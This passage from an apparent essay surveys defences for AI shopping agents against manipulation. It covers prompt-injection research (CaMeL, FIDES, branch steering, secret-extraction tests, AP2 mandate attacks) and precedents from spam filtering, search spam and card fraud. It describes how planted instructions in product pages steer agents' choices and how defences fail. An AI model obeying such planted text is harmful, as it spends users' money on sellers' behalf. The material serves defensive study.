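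The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to plan this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, its technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent the older attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can always trick into using its special powers for them. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can reach any tool the model can use, and limit those tools with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

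David C also relays the rule that once a model reads someone's text, it should have no more permissions than that person. A shopping agent that followed this rule strictly could not buy anything after opening a product page, because the seller who wrote the page has no right to spend the buyer's money. A useful agent has to keep some of its permissions, so the question is how tightly to limit them.

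### Keeping sellers' text out of the plan

An agent receives the user's request before it reads any seller's text, so it can make its plan then and stick to it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) works this way. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step.

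Suppose the user wants a quiet dehumidifier for under $200. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that searches a store, collects each machine's price and noise level, and buys the quietest one under $200. The second model extracts the prices and noise levels from the product pages, but it has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and places the order.

If a product page contains an instruction to email the user's address to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the second model can't add one. But the second model can still supply a wrong value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob a document at the email address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with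 another. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before the program uses a tool, a rule written in code checks the tags. If the address came from untrusted text and the user doesn't already trust it, CaMeL can refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

Such rules are harder to write for shopping. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. In a shop, the price comes from the seller, so this rule would block every purchase at a listed price. A workable rule would have to allow the seller's price within limits, such as a maximum price and a list of approved shops.

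Somebody also has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can. CaMeL checks each rule only when the program reaches the tool it applies to, which may be at the last step, so badly chosen rules can waste the work done before then. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs and shows the planning model how the plan could break a rule, so that the model can correct it. The check is conservative and may reject some safe plans.

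*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planning model only a label for it. If the model has to read the text itself, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and code blocks risky actions such as payments. Alternatively, a second model without tools can read the text and give an answer, such as yes or no, that is too short to contain a planted instruction.

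Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table compares the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking, to show how much the rules hinder ordinary work.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | FIDES with rules |
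|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were deliberate, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which an attacker would exploit. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mishandled the stored text. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, so a current one would probably lose less performance.

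Separation is harder for agents that click through web pages, as Muse does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't look at the screen, so it has to prepare for every likely situation, such as a cookie notice that covers the page. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance under this system.

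It also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The agent follows the part of its plan that deals with cookie notices, clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker has influenced which branch of the plan the agent takes, without adding anything to the plan.

A dishonest seller just needs to influence the second model's answer. Suppose that model may answer only with a number from 1 to 8 to say which of eight dehumidifiers is best. The number can't carry an instruction to steal anything, but the seller can still manipulate the model into picking their dehumidifier.

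### Checks in ordinary code

Rules in program code have an advantage over rules in a model's instructions because an attacker can't get around them by persuasion. Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared the two in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They put three secrets, such as an access token, into the standing instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten prompts per round and building on the most successful ones.

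No single defence failed completely in the first 25 rounds, but most did when the attacker had up to 500. The table shows when each defence reached a leak score of 0.9 out of 1, which is roughly the same as giving away all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Screen the user's messages for attacks | 39 |
| Tell the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Mark the user's text as data | 84 |
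| Rank the standing instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeat the security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Check the model's replies in code | Did not fail |

The last defence is a simple program that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions. With it in place, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks over three runs.

That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the program that scored the leaks looked for exact text, just as the filter did. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter, the reply would have passed the filter and counted as safe. The attacker used the same scores to choose which prompts to develop, so it would have gained little from prompts that caused such leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs can miss encoded or reworded leaks. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which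 sells tests of such defences. The evidence that the other defences failed is more convincing, because an exact copy of a secret is certainly a leak.

The result applies to shopping where the provider knows exactly what the agent must not do. Code can search outgoing messages for the user's card number. It can also check that an order costs no more than $200, contains one item, goes to the user's home and doesn't start a subscription. A blocked order is also a useful warning. David C recommends logging failed actions because attackers usually have to refine their methods, and early failures can reveal the attack.

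But there is no list of bad dehumidifiers for code to search, so it can't judge the agent's choice in the same way.

### Payment tokens and signed mandates

A payment token stands in for a card number and works only under certain conditions. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes tokens with a spending limit and an expiry time, and Stripe ties each one to a single seller. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows $10 and expires after 24 hours. A thief who steals such a token from a shop doesn't get the card number and can't spend the money elsewhere. A single-use token is stricter because it stops working after one payment.

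The drawback is that the agent needs a new token for every shop. Mastercard and Visa offer agent tokens that work at any seller accepting agent payments, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. These are more convenient, but a deceived agent can spend the user's money in more places. Neither kind of token helps if the agent buys from a fake shop, because it will give that shop a valid token.

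Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two ways to use one. If the user is present, the shop signs the final cart, and the user reviews and approves it on a screen that no language model controls. The mandate includes a code calculated from the cart's contents, so if anyone changes the item or the price afterwards, the code no longer matches and the shop must reject the order.

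If the user is away, the agent can complete the purchase within limits that the user signed beforehand. These can include approved merchants, permitted items, a budget, a range of dates and rules for repeat purchases, according to a guide by the payments firm Eco. The shop and the payment firms check the order against the limits that concern them. AP2 requires them to do this in ordinary code, even if they use language models for other work.

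A mandate therefore prevents anyone from changing an approved order or exceeding the user's limits, but it doesn't prevent them from manipulating the agent's choice of product. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. After they planted an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and the mandates were still valid. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and now dated model. Newer agents would probably resist such instructions more often, but their mandates would still be valid when they didn't.

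Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about the second version in *Beyond the Mandate*. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk, including manipulation of what the agent reads before anyone signs.

### Faults in the protocols themselves

The software these controls depend on can also have faults. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) found 33 weaknesses in three platforms, including one attack that chains three of the others together. AP2 had 14, an agent platform called CoralOS had 11, and Fetch.ai's uAgents had 8. Louck classes them as structural, meaning an attacker can exploit them whichever language model the agent uses.

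Some of the weaknesses undermine the limits on payments. A server that receives a single-use token has to check that it is unused and then mark it as spent. If two requests arrive almost together, both can pass the check before the server marks the token. When Louck ran two server processes side by side, the same token paid twice in 30% of trials when the check and the marking were 0.1 milliseconds apart, and in 57% when they were 2 milliseconds apart.

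CoralOS could send a payment to the wrong person because, when it hired an agent from another server, it asked that server where to send the money and accepted whatever address came back. It also wrote agents' passwords to its logs, where Louck found one logged 138 milliseconds after a session began. Louck also reports that the AP2 specification itself does not enforce limits on who may receive a payment.

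The evidence on AP2 is weaker than the total of 14 weaknesses suggests. Louck demonstrated only one of them on a running system and inferred the rest from Google's sample code, which a real payment service might not use unchanged. Google's reward programme for security reports declined the AP2 findings. None of the experiments moved real money.

Faults like these are also easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. When Louck combined checking and marking a token into one indivisible step, double payments fell to zero. CoralOS had already fixed a similar fault in a newer version. Majumdar and Chavan's assumption that repairs work and last is more plausible for a payment server than for a language model, because a developer can find and rewrite the faulty code.

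### Spending limits, approved shops and the user's approval

A spending limit caps how much a deceived agent can lose, but the right level is hard to choose. Suppose a suitable dehumidifier costs $150 and the user allows $200. A fake shop can take the whole $200, and a real one can overcharge by $50. A limit of $160 would reduce the possible overcharge to $10, but the agent would have to give up if the price rose to $165. The user also needs a limit on total spending, since ten $200 orders would cost $2,000 without exceeding a per-order limit of $200.

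A list of approved shops would stop the agent from paying a fake shop that isn't on it, though an approved shop could still exaggerate. The list would also limit the user's choice, because it excludes honest shops that are new or little known, including some with better prices. Approval works less well on marketplaces. Aviv and colleagues point out that a mandate may name only the marketplace, while an unnamed seller supplies the product and sets the price.

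Asking the user to approve each order catches some mistakes that code can't, such as the wrong colour or an unwanted brand. In six of Debi and colleagues' ten trials, the planted product clearly contradicted the user's request, so a shopper who read the order would probably have rejected it. In the other four, the product at least partly matched the request, so the shopper would have had less reason to object. The trials did not include real shoppers, so they don't show how many would have read the order.

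People may not read every request. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, warns of "user fatigue", and Willison explains that people who face constant requests may start saying yes to everything. Costa and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue. Even experts make mistakes when tired. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. These warnings and Hunt's case don't show how often shoppers approve an order without reading it.

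Inattention could make user approval much less effective. If users catch 80% of bad orders when they read the requests carefully, but read only a quarter of them, approval stops 20% of bad orders. Fewer requests might work better. An agent could buy a familiar product from a familiar shop without asking, and ask only when the shop is new, the price is unusually high or the delivery address has changed. Users would then have more reason to pay attention to each request, though manipulators would also have a stronger incentive to aim for orders that don't need approval.

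### What caps do to the rest of the contest

Smaller losses make surges in manipulation easier to tolerate. At the peak of the cycle in the inspection game, the expected loss was $9.60 per purchase. With a loss of $20 instead of $80, it would be $2.40, well below the $6 benefit. However, the controls also reduce that benefit. If approvals and failed orders take up $2 worth of the user's time per purchase, the benefit falls to $4 and the tolerable success rate for manipulation falls to 20%.

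Caps can also give the provider less reason to look for manipulation. If they also cut the provider's loss per missed manipulation from $20 to $5, inspections would pay for themselves only when 20% of sellers manipulated, instead of 5%. The rest point would move to 20%, and the share of listings with a missed manipulation would rise from 4% to 16%. With an agent that picks listings at random, the user's expected loss would be 16% of $20, or $3.20, the same as before the caps.

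Spending caps help users if the provider still has a strong reason to inspect, which depends partly on who pays for refunds. They also help if they make manipulation so unprofitable that sellers give up. A criminal who can steal $20 instead of $600 may not bother, but a seller who profits from slanted wording loses nothing from a spending cap.

### A worse purchase within the user's permission

Suppose the user allows the agent to spend $200 at three well-known shops. A quiet dehumidifier costs $150 at one of them, but slanted wording persuades the agent to pay $190 for a louder machine at another. The price is under the limit, the shop is on the list, the token is valid and the mandate matches the cart. The user sees an ordinary product at an acceptable price and approves it. A right of return helps only if the user notices that the purchase was a poor choice and thinks returning it is worth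 the trouble.

Small losses like this can become the main problem once caps have reduced the large ones. In the earlier example of $600 thefts and $15 overpayments, the expected loss per purchase was $3.00 from theft and $1.50 from slanted wording. A $200 spending limit reduces the expected loss from theft to $1.00 but doesn't change the loss from slanted wording, which then accounts for 60% of the total. If slanted wording succeeded in a third of purchases, it would cost an average of $5.00 per purchase. Together with the remaining theft, that would cancel the $6 benefit of using the agent, even if every purchase stayed within the user's limits.

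## Spam filtering and search spam as precedents

Email providers and search engines have fought manipulators for more than twenty years. Email spam is better documented, but search spam is closer to the problem of shopping agents, because many of the manipulators are ordinary businesses and an agent would read the product reviews they distort.

### From a threat to a managed cost

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. In December 2006, a *New York Times* headline reported that spam had doubled. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* opens by quoting both.

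The security firm Kaspersky (2026) classified 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, down from its figure of 56% for 2017 (Bisson, 2018). But little of it reaches an inbox. Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Every product, safer in all kinds of ways*. Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)* reports nearly 15 billion blocked messages a day and about 1.8 billion users. If 0.1% got through, that would be about 15 million messages a day, or three a year for each user. Most people probably get more unwanted mail than that. Google can count only the spam it recognises, and it may not count a shop's newsletter that someone no longer wants.

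Filters also score highly in independent tests. Virus Bulletin (2026), which tests security products, found that one filter caught 99.982% of spam without blocking any wanted mail. However, half of the products in the test took part privately (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*), so the published scores may make filters in general look better than they are.

This protection is expensive. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue therefore cost other people about $100, not counting costs outside the United States. They add that the damage would have been much greater if companies had not invested in anti-spam technology.

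### The game between filter and spammer

A learning filter uses past examples to estimate how likely each word is to appear in spam and in wanted mail, then combines these estimates to classify a new message. Users supply many of the examples by marking messages as spam. Early filters of this kind worked well until spammers learned to disguise their messages, for instance by adding words common in wanted mail.

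Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, so the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get the message past the filter, and makes them only if

cost of the changes < gain from getting through.

In the tests, a spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 for each word added or replaced, and so could change about 20 words before the penalties outweighed the gain. The filter was penalised at least ten times as heavily for blocking a wanted message as for letting spam through, because losing an important email can be disastrous.

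Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allows for disguise. When a message arrives, this filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and adds up their probabilities:

P(message | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over all those originals.

The table shows results for 481 spam messages and 2,412 wanted ones from a linguistics mailing list, with blocking a wanted message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam.

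| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed | Wanted mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Allows for disguise | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Allows for disguise | Replaces words with synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Added words defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the improved filter recovered all of the loss. But the improved filter had the big advantage of information about the spammer's costs and strategy. The spammer also knew exactly how the ordinary filter worked. Lowd and Meek call that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they also show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to get past them, so spammers who start without this knowledge may soon gain it.

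Dalvi and colleagues also had the filter and the spammer play repeatedly, with the spammer adding words to its messages. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values. The spammer used the most innocent-looking words, so the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words until they looked innocent again, and went back to using them. This cycle resembles the one in the inspection game. Even so, the improved filter did much better than the ordinary one in every round.

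Real filters have to adapt just as constantly. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. A language model Google trained on spam, phishing and malware helps Gmail block 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024).

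Better filters can increase the amount of spam sent. If a filter lets through one message in 1,000 instead of one in 100, a spammer has to send ten times as many messages to reach the same number of people. That may still be worthwhile when sending costs almost nothing. Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008) find in *Spam* that filters alone may make the problem worse if spammers respond by sending many variants of each message.

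### Sender identity and large providers

Sender authentication lets an email provider check that a message comes from the domain it names, such as a shop's web address. This makes it harder to impersonate a trusted company and lets the provider track complaints by domain. It doesn't prove that the sender is honest, since a spammer can buy a new domain and authenticate messages from it.

Gmail has built on this with rules that, since February 2024, have applied to anyone who sends 5,000 or more emails a day, according to Expanded Ramblings. Leave Me Alone, which makes a tool for unsubscribing from mailing lists, reports that Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025 and now rejects some mail that breaks the rules. The rules exploit spammers' need for volume, since sending ten million messages a day while keeping each domain below the threshold would take more than 2,000 domains.

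Spam filtering also benefits from a few large companies handling so much of the world's email. When some Gmail users report a message, Google can protect all the others from it, and a business that wants to reach Gmail's 1.8 billion users has little choice but to follow Google's rules. The owner of a small mail server has neither advantage. But one large provider's mistake can cut an honest sender off from a large share of its readers.

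### Following the money

Some of the most effective pressure on spammers came from outside email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced how spammers made money from drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders.

One email advertised a site selling Viagra. The site's domain came from a Russian registrar, its web page from a computer in Brazil and its payment service from a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from India ten days later. Interrupting any of these services would have stopped the sale, but most were easy to replace. Many domains cost less than $1 each in bulk, and criminals sold access to hacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand.

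Banks were much harder to replace. A seller needed a bank to accept its card payments, few banks would knowingly take such business, and opening a new account took days or weeks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers could refuse payments to banks that served these sellers, and could update their list faster than the sellers could find new banks.

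Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against expecting this to end spam. Spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and a lot of spam doesn't sell goods.

Card networks and brand owners soon put the idea into practice. Brand owners ordered counterfeit products, identified the bank that took each payment, and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that a manager in the business told colleagues that Visa had begun imposing fines of $25,000 per domain in November 2011.

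*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 of the sales networks that paid spammers commission. The researchers placed repeated orders over two years and recorded which merchant account received each payment. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order after an account went out of use.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
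| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks rather than close. But banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue for months, so a seller who changed banks could lose more than $1 million.

Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most. The campaign against them covered every network and each new account, so a bank that took them on could expect trouble almost at once. By late 2011, one participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software networks had closed. In inspection-game terms, the brand owners had credibly committed to keep inspecting.

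The campaign against online pharmacies was less thorough, and the pharmacies were larger and more profitable. Many survived by screening out test buyers. Some telephoned new customers, and others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. One marketer said only about 10% of orders were going through.

Email spam as a whole shows bounded loss, since email remains useful but requires permanent spending on defence. The contest has no visible rest point, because spammers keep changing their messages and providers keep changing their filters. The evidence for dynamic stability is also weak, because spam's share of traffic has drifted down over the years and the figures don't show it returning to a particular level after a shock. The filters, sender rules and payment pressure overlapped, so we can't tell from the decline in spam's share how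 much each contributed.

### Search spam

Search engines rank pages partly by their text and partly by the links that point to them. Manipulators create or buy links to make a page look popular (link spam), or publish large numbers of pages with little useful content, written to match common searches (content spam). Search engines respond by removing spam sites and changing how they score pages (ranking updates).

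Search engines can't simply penalise optimisation, because most websites do it. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of search engine optimisation. Their own study covers the searches that matter most for shopping, using 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones". They collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They obtained Google's results through Startpage, which passes them on.

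Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the reviewer a commission when a reader clicks through or buys. These reviewers have a reason to recommend products whether or not they are good, and may earn more by improving a page's rank than by testing products. The table compares the three search engines with ChatNoir, a simple research engine that searches a fixed collection of popular pages. The last column covers only the sites that appeared most often.

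| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Leading sites that were spam or low-effort review sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 24% |
| Bing | 42% | 37% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 45% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 13% |

Only 2.35% of the pages in ChatNoir's collection had affiliate links. Part of the difference isn't due to spam, since a search for the best headphones should return reviews, and ChatNoir returned fewer of them. An affiliate link also doesn't make a review bad. But pages with such links tended to use simpler and more repetitive language, and the highest-ranked pages had the most affiliate links on average.

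Bevendorff and colleagues' results best fitted a pattern in which search engines and spammers took turns winning, rather than one in which search engines were either winning or losing overall. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished after an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised pages fell. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained ground.

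Over the whole period, affiliate spam on Google seems to have declined somewhat. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. But the language of the results became more repetitive on all three search engines, which suggests that their quality may not have improved. Repetitiveness is an indirect measure of quality, and the study included no survey of whether the reviews helped readers choose.

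Reputable publishers also benefited. Magazines were the most common newcomers to the leading sites, and Bevendorff and colleagues infer that adding a section of weak reviews to a respected site is profitable. Some spam sites began as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced pages. Sellers can therefore profit by exploiting a good reputation, which weakens the assumption that established sellers have too much to lose from manipulation.

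Search spam repeatedly returns after updates, so the contest has not settled. People continue to use search engines, which suggests that losses are bounded, but the evidence is weaker than for email because users often don't notice low-quality reviews. The study also ended in 2023, when AI-written pages were less common. A more recent Search Engine Journal article, *Why Google’s Spam Problem Is Getting Worse*, argues that Google is now losing, but this is an opinion from within the industry, not a measurement.

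### How well the comparison fits shopping agents

An attempt costs very little in all three contests but, unlike dishonest sellers, email spammers need volume. Levchenko and colleagues describe tens of billions of spam messages a day. Even at 10 billion, Rao and Reiley's revenue estimate works out at about five cents per thousand messages. This volume gives a provider many chances to spot a campaign. A seller needs to edit only one product page and wait for agents to read it, as a search spammer waits for visitors, so limits on bulk sending have no close equivalent for shopping agents.

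A success is also worth far more in shopping than in email spam. In the inspection game, a successful manipulation earned the seller an extra $10. If it worked on only one agent visit in a thousand, the seller would still earn an extra $10 per thousand visits, about 180 times as much as the spammer. A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts could therefore make most email spam unprofitable but leave manipulation of shopping agents profitable.

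Users also lose more when the manipulation targets a shopping agent. A spam message in the inbox usually wastes a few seconds, because the reader still has to be persuaded to buy something. Someone reading search results can likewise close a bad review and open another. A shopping agent takes over much of that judgement, so text that gets past the provider's defences can lead directly to a purchase.

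Manipulators get quick feedback in email, search and AI shopping. A spammer can open an email account and see whether a message arrives, and a seller can test a page on a consumer agent. The speed of defenders' feedback varies much more. Email users can report spam as soon as they see it, and a provider can update its filter quickly. Google's ranking updates came about once every five weeks during Bevendorff and colleagues' study and could take two weeks to roll out. A shopper can't discover that a dehumidifier is too loud until it arrives, and by then the agent may have recommended it to many others.

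Many shoppers will never notice, so marketplaces will lack the kind of data that spam filters mainly train on. They could replace some of it with test purchases, as the brand owners did. But the brand owners only had to find out which bank took the money, while a marketplace would have to measure the product. Buying a fifth of all listings, the inspection rate in the original game, would be far too expensive, so the marketplace would have to concentrate on flagged listings and products that agents choose unusually often.

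The comparison with email is weakest where unwanted content resembles wanted content. Email has some grey areas. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that some people want to receive commercial spam, and the pharmacies' sales support this. Răileanu and Luca find that attackers increasingly hide email threats behind ordinary business processes. Still, most users would agree about most email spam, while search spam is harder to classify. When Bevendorff and Wiegmann independently sorted the leading sites into seven categories, they agreed only about three-quarters of the time, and most of their disagreements were over whether a site was a magazine, a low-effort review site or outright spam.

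This suggests that the two precedents apply to different kinds of manipulation. Planted instructions are more like email spam, since no shopper wants an agent to obey them and a provider can test whether the agent does. False and slanted listings are more like search spam, because they come from businesses that also publish useful information. Pressure on banks could drive out fake shops and counterfeiters, but a bank has little reason to close the account of a shop that sells a real dehumidifier and exaggerates its performance.

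## Payment fraud and the question of who pays

Card fraud has never stopped, but for many years it has taken only a small share of spending. *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), from the trade publication Nilson Report, puts worldwide losses at $33.41 billion in 2024, on card volume of $51.92 trillion. That was 6.4 cents per $100, down from 6.6 cents in 2023, according to Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*. Nilson's earlier estimates were about 5.2 cents in 2012 and 7.2 cents in 2016.

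Fraud rates vary between countries. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* reports fraud of about 7.2 cents per $100 on Australian cards, down from 7.8 cents a year earlier. British card issuers lost a higher share in 2008, about 12 pence per £100, though that is still only 0.12%. The United States accounts for nearly 42% of the world's losses, according to Nilson Report.

Card fraud is therefore a good example of bounded loss. The losses may stay bounded because card rules mostly make banks and shops pay for fraud, and banks and shops can act to reduce it.

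### What keeps card fraud small

US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the card networks usually waive that. For a lost or stolen debit card, the limit is generally also $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days, as Colliander (2026) explains in *Bankerna*. The issuing bank, the merchant or a payment processor bears the rest. In the inspection game, manipulation fell when the provider lost more from each case it missed. Card issuers are in a similar position, since every fraud they miss may cost them money.

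A customer can also dispute a payment. The issuer then takes the money back through the merchant's bank (a chargeback), and the merchant can contest it with evidence such as a delivery record. Chargebacks cover theft, as well as goods that never arrive or don't match their description. If the merchant has disappeared, its bank may bear the loss. This risk gives banks a reason to vet the merchants they serve, and it helped make the pressure on spammers' banks effective.

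Customers can abuse this protection by disputing purchases they really made, which the industry calls first-party misuse. In a survey by the Merchant Risk Council (2026), a trade association, 64% of merchants said it was increasing.

Before approving a payment, the issuer's software estimates the probability of fraud, p, from details such as the amount, the place, the device and the customer's past spending. Suppose that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the issuer $100, and that declining an honest one costs it $5 in lost fees and goodwill. The issuer does better to decline the payment if

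100p > 5(1 − p),

which means if p is above 4.8%. For a $1,000 payment with the same $5 cost of a wrongful refusal, the threshold falls to 0.5%. An issuer that follows this rule accepts some fraud because stopping all of it would mean refusing too many honest customers.

Shopping agents make these estimates harder. An agent's order can look like theft because it may be placed at 3 a.m., from a data centre, at a shop the customer has never used. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* warns that the usual assumptions about intent, authentication and liability no longer hold when agents act for users.

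### Chip cards moved the fraud online

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal can copy it. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes a copied card much less useful. To get banks and shops to pay for the new equipment, the card networks changed the liability rules. If only the bank or only the shop had adopted chips, the other paid for counterfeit fraud. This change took effect for most US shops in October 2015.

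Counterfeiting became harder, but criminals could still type a stolen card number into a website. The table compares in-person fraud with fraud by internet, telephone or post. The British figures come from APACS, the payments industry's trade body at the time, and the US figures come from the Federal Reserve. The British in-person figures cover only shops in the UK.

| Country and years | Fraud in person | Remote fraud |
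|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2004 to 2008 | £219 million to £99 million | £151 million to £328 million |
| United States, 2015 to 2016 | $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion | $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion |

Online shopping was growing anyway, so chips did not cause all of the increase in remote fraud. But total fraud in the US rose from about $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion in the first full year after the change. A defence against one type of fraud can be well worth having even if it reduces total losses by much less than the amount of fraud it stops.

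European regulators then introduced strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof for many electronic payments: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. In a 2024 joint report, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Payments abroad differ in other ways too, so authentication probably explains only part of the gap.

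Like a signed mandate, a fingerprint proves what the user approved, but not that the agent chose well.

### Scams in which the victim approves the payment

In an authorised payment scam, a criminal persuades someone to send money, perhaps by posing as a builder with an unpaid invoice or by advertising a car that doesn't exist. The victim uses the right device and password, so many of the usual signs of theft are missing. Deceiving a shopping agent is closer to this kind of scam than to card theft, because the agent also has permission to pay but is misled about whom or what it is paying for.

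Such scams have become more prominent as technical defences have improved. Visa (2026) reports that fraud involving payment tokens stored on phones and other devices fell by 9.6% in a year. Losses from enumeration, in which criminals guess card details by trying many combinations, fell by 16%. But Visa also identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scam-related fraud in the second half of 2025, and it now calls scams a primary threat.

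Card rules on unauthorised use don't help much here, because the customer authorised the payment. In Britain, however, a Payment Systems Regulator rule has since 7 October 2024 required banks to reimburse customers whom scammers tricked into authorising a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Before the rule, the receiving bank often paid little, even though it had opened the scammer's account.

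The rule leaves customers some reason to be careful. A bank can deduct up to £100 from a refund, and it can refuse to pay if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

Victims have recovered more of their money as a result. The regulator reported that banks returned 86% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule during its first three months, compared with about two-thirds of losses in 2023, when most large banks followed a voluntary code.

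The effect on the number of scams is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule applied for less than three months of 2024. In the first half of 2025, cases fell by 8% from a year earlier, while losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million. The fall in cases doesn't support some people's fear that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, but banks had also strengthened their checks, which could have hidden such an effect.

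The rule also does not cover disputes with genuine sellers. A customer who transfers money to a fake dehumidifier shop can claim a refund from the bank, but one who buys a noisy machine from a real shop has to complain to the shop. A regulator that extended the rule to shopping agents would have to decide whether to keep a similar exclusion, which would leave most persuasive manipulation uncovered.

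### Losses that nobody refunds

Fake reviews have no equivalent of a chargeback. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied how Amazon sellers buy fake reviews through private Facebook groups. A recruit orders the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price, sometimes adding a small commission. Because the recruit bought the product, the review can carry Amazon's "verified purchase" label.
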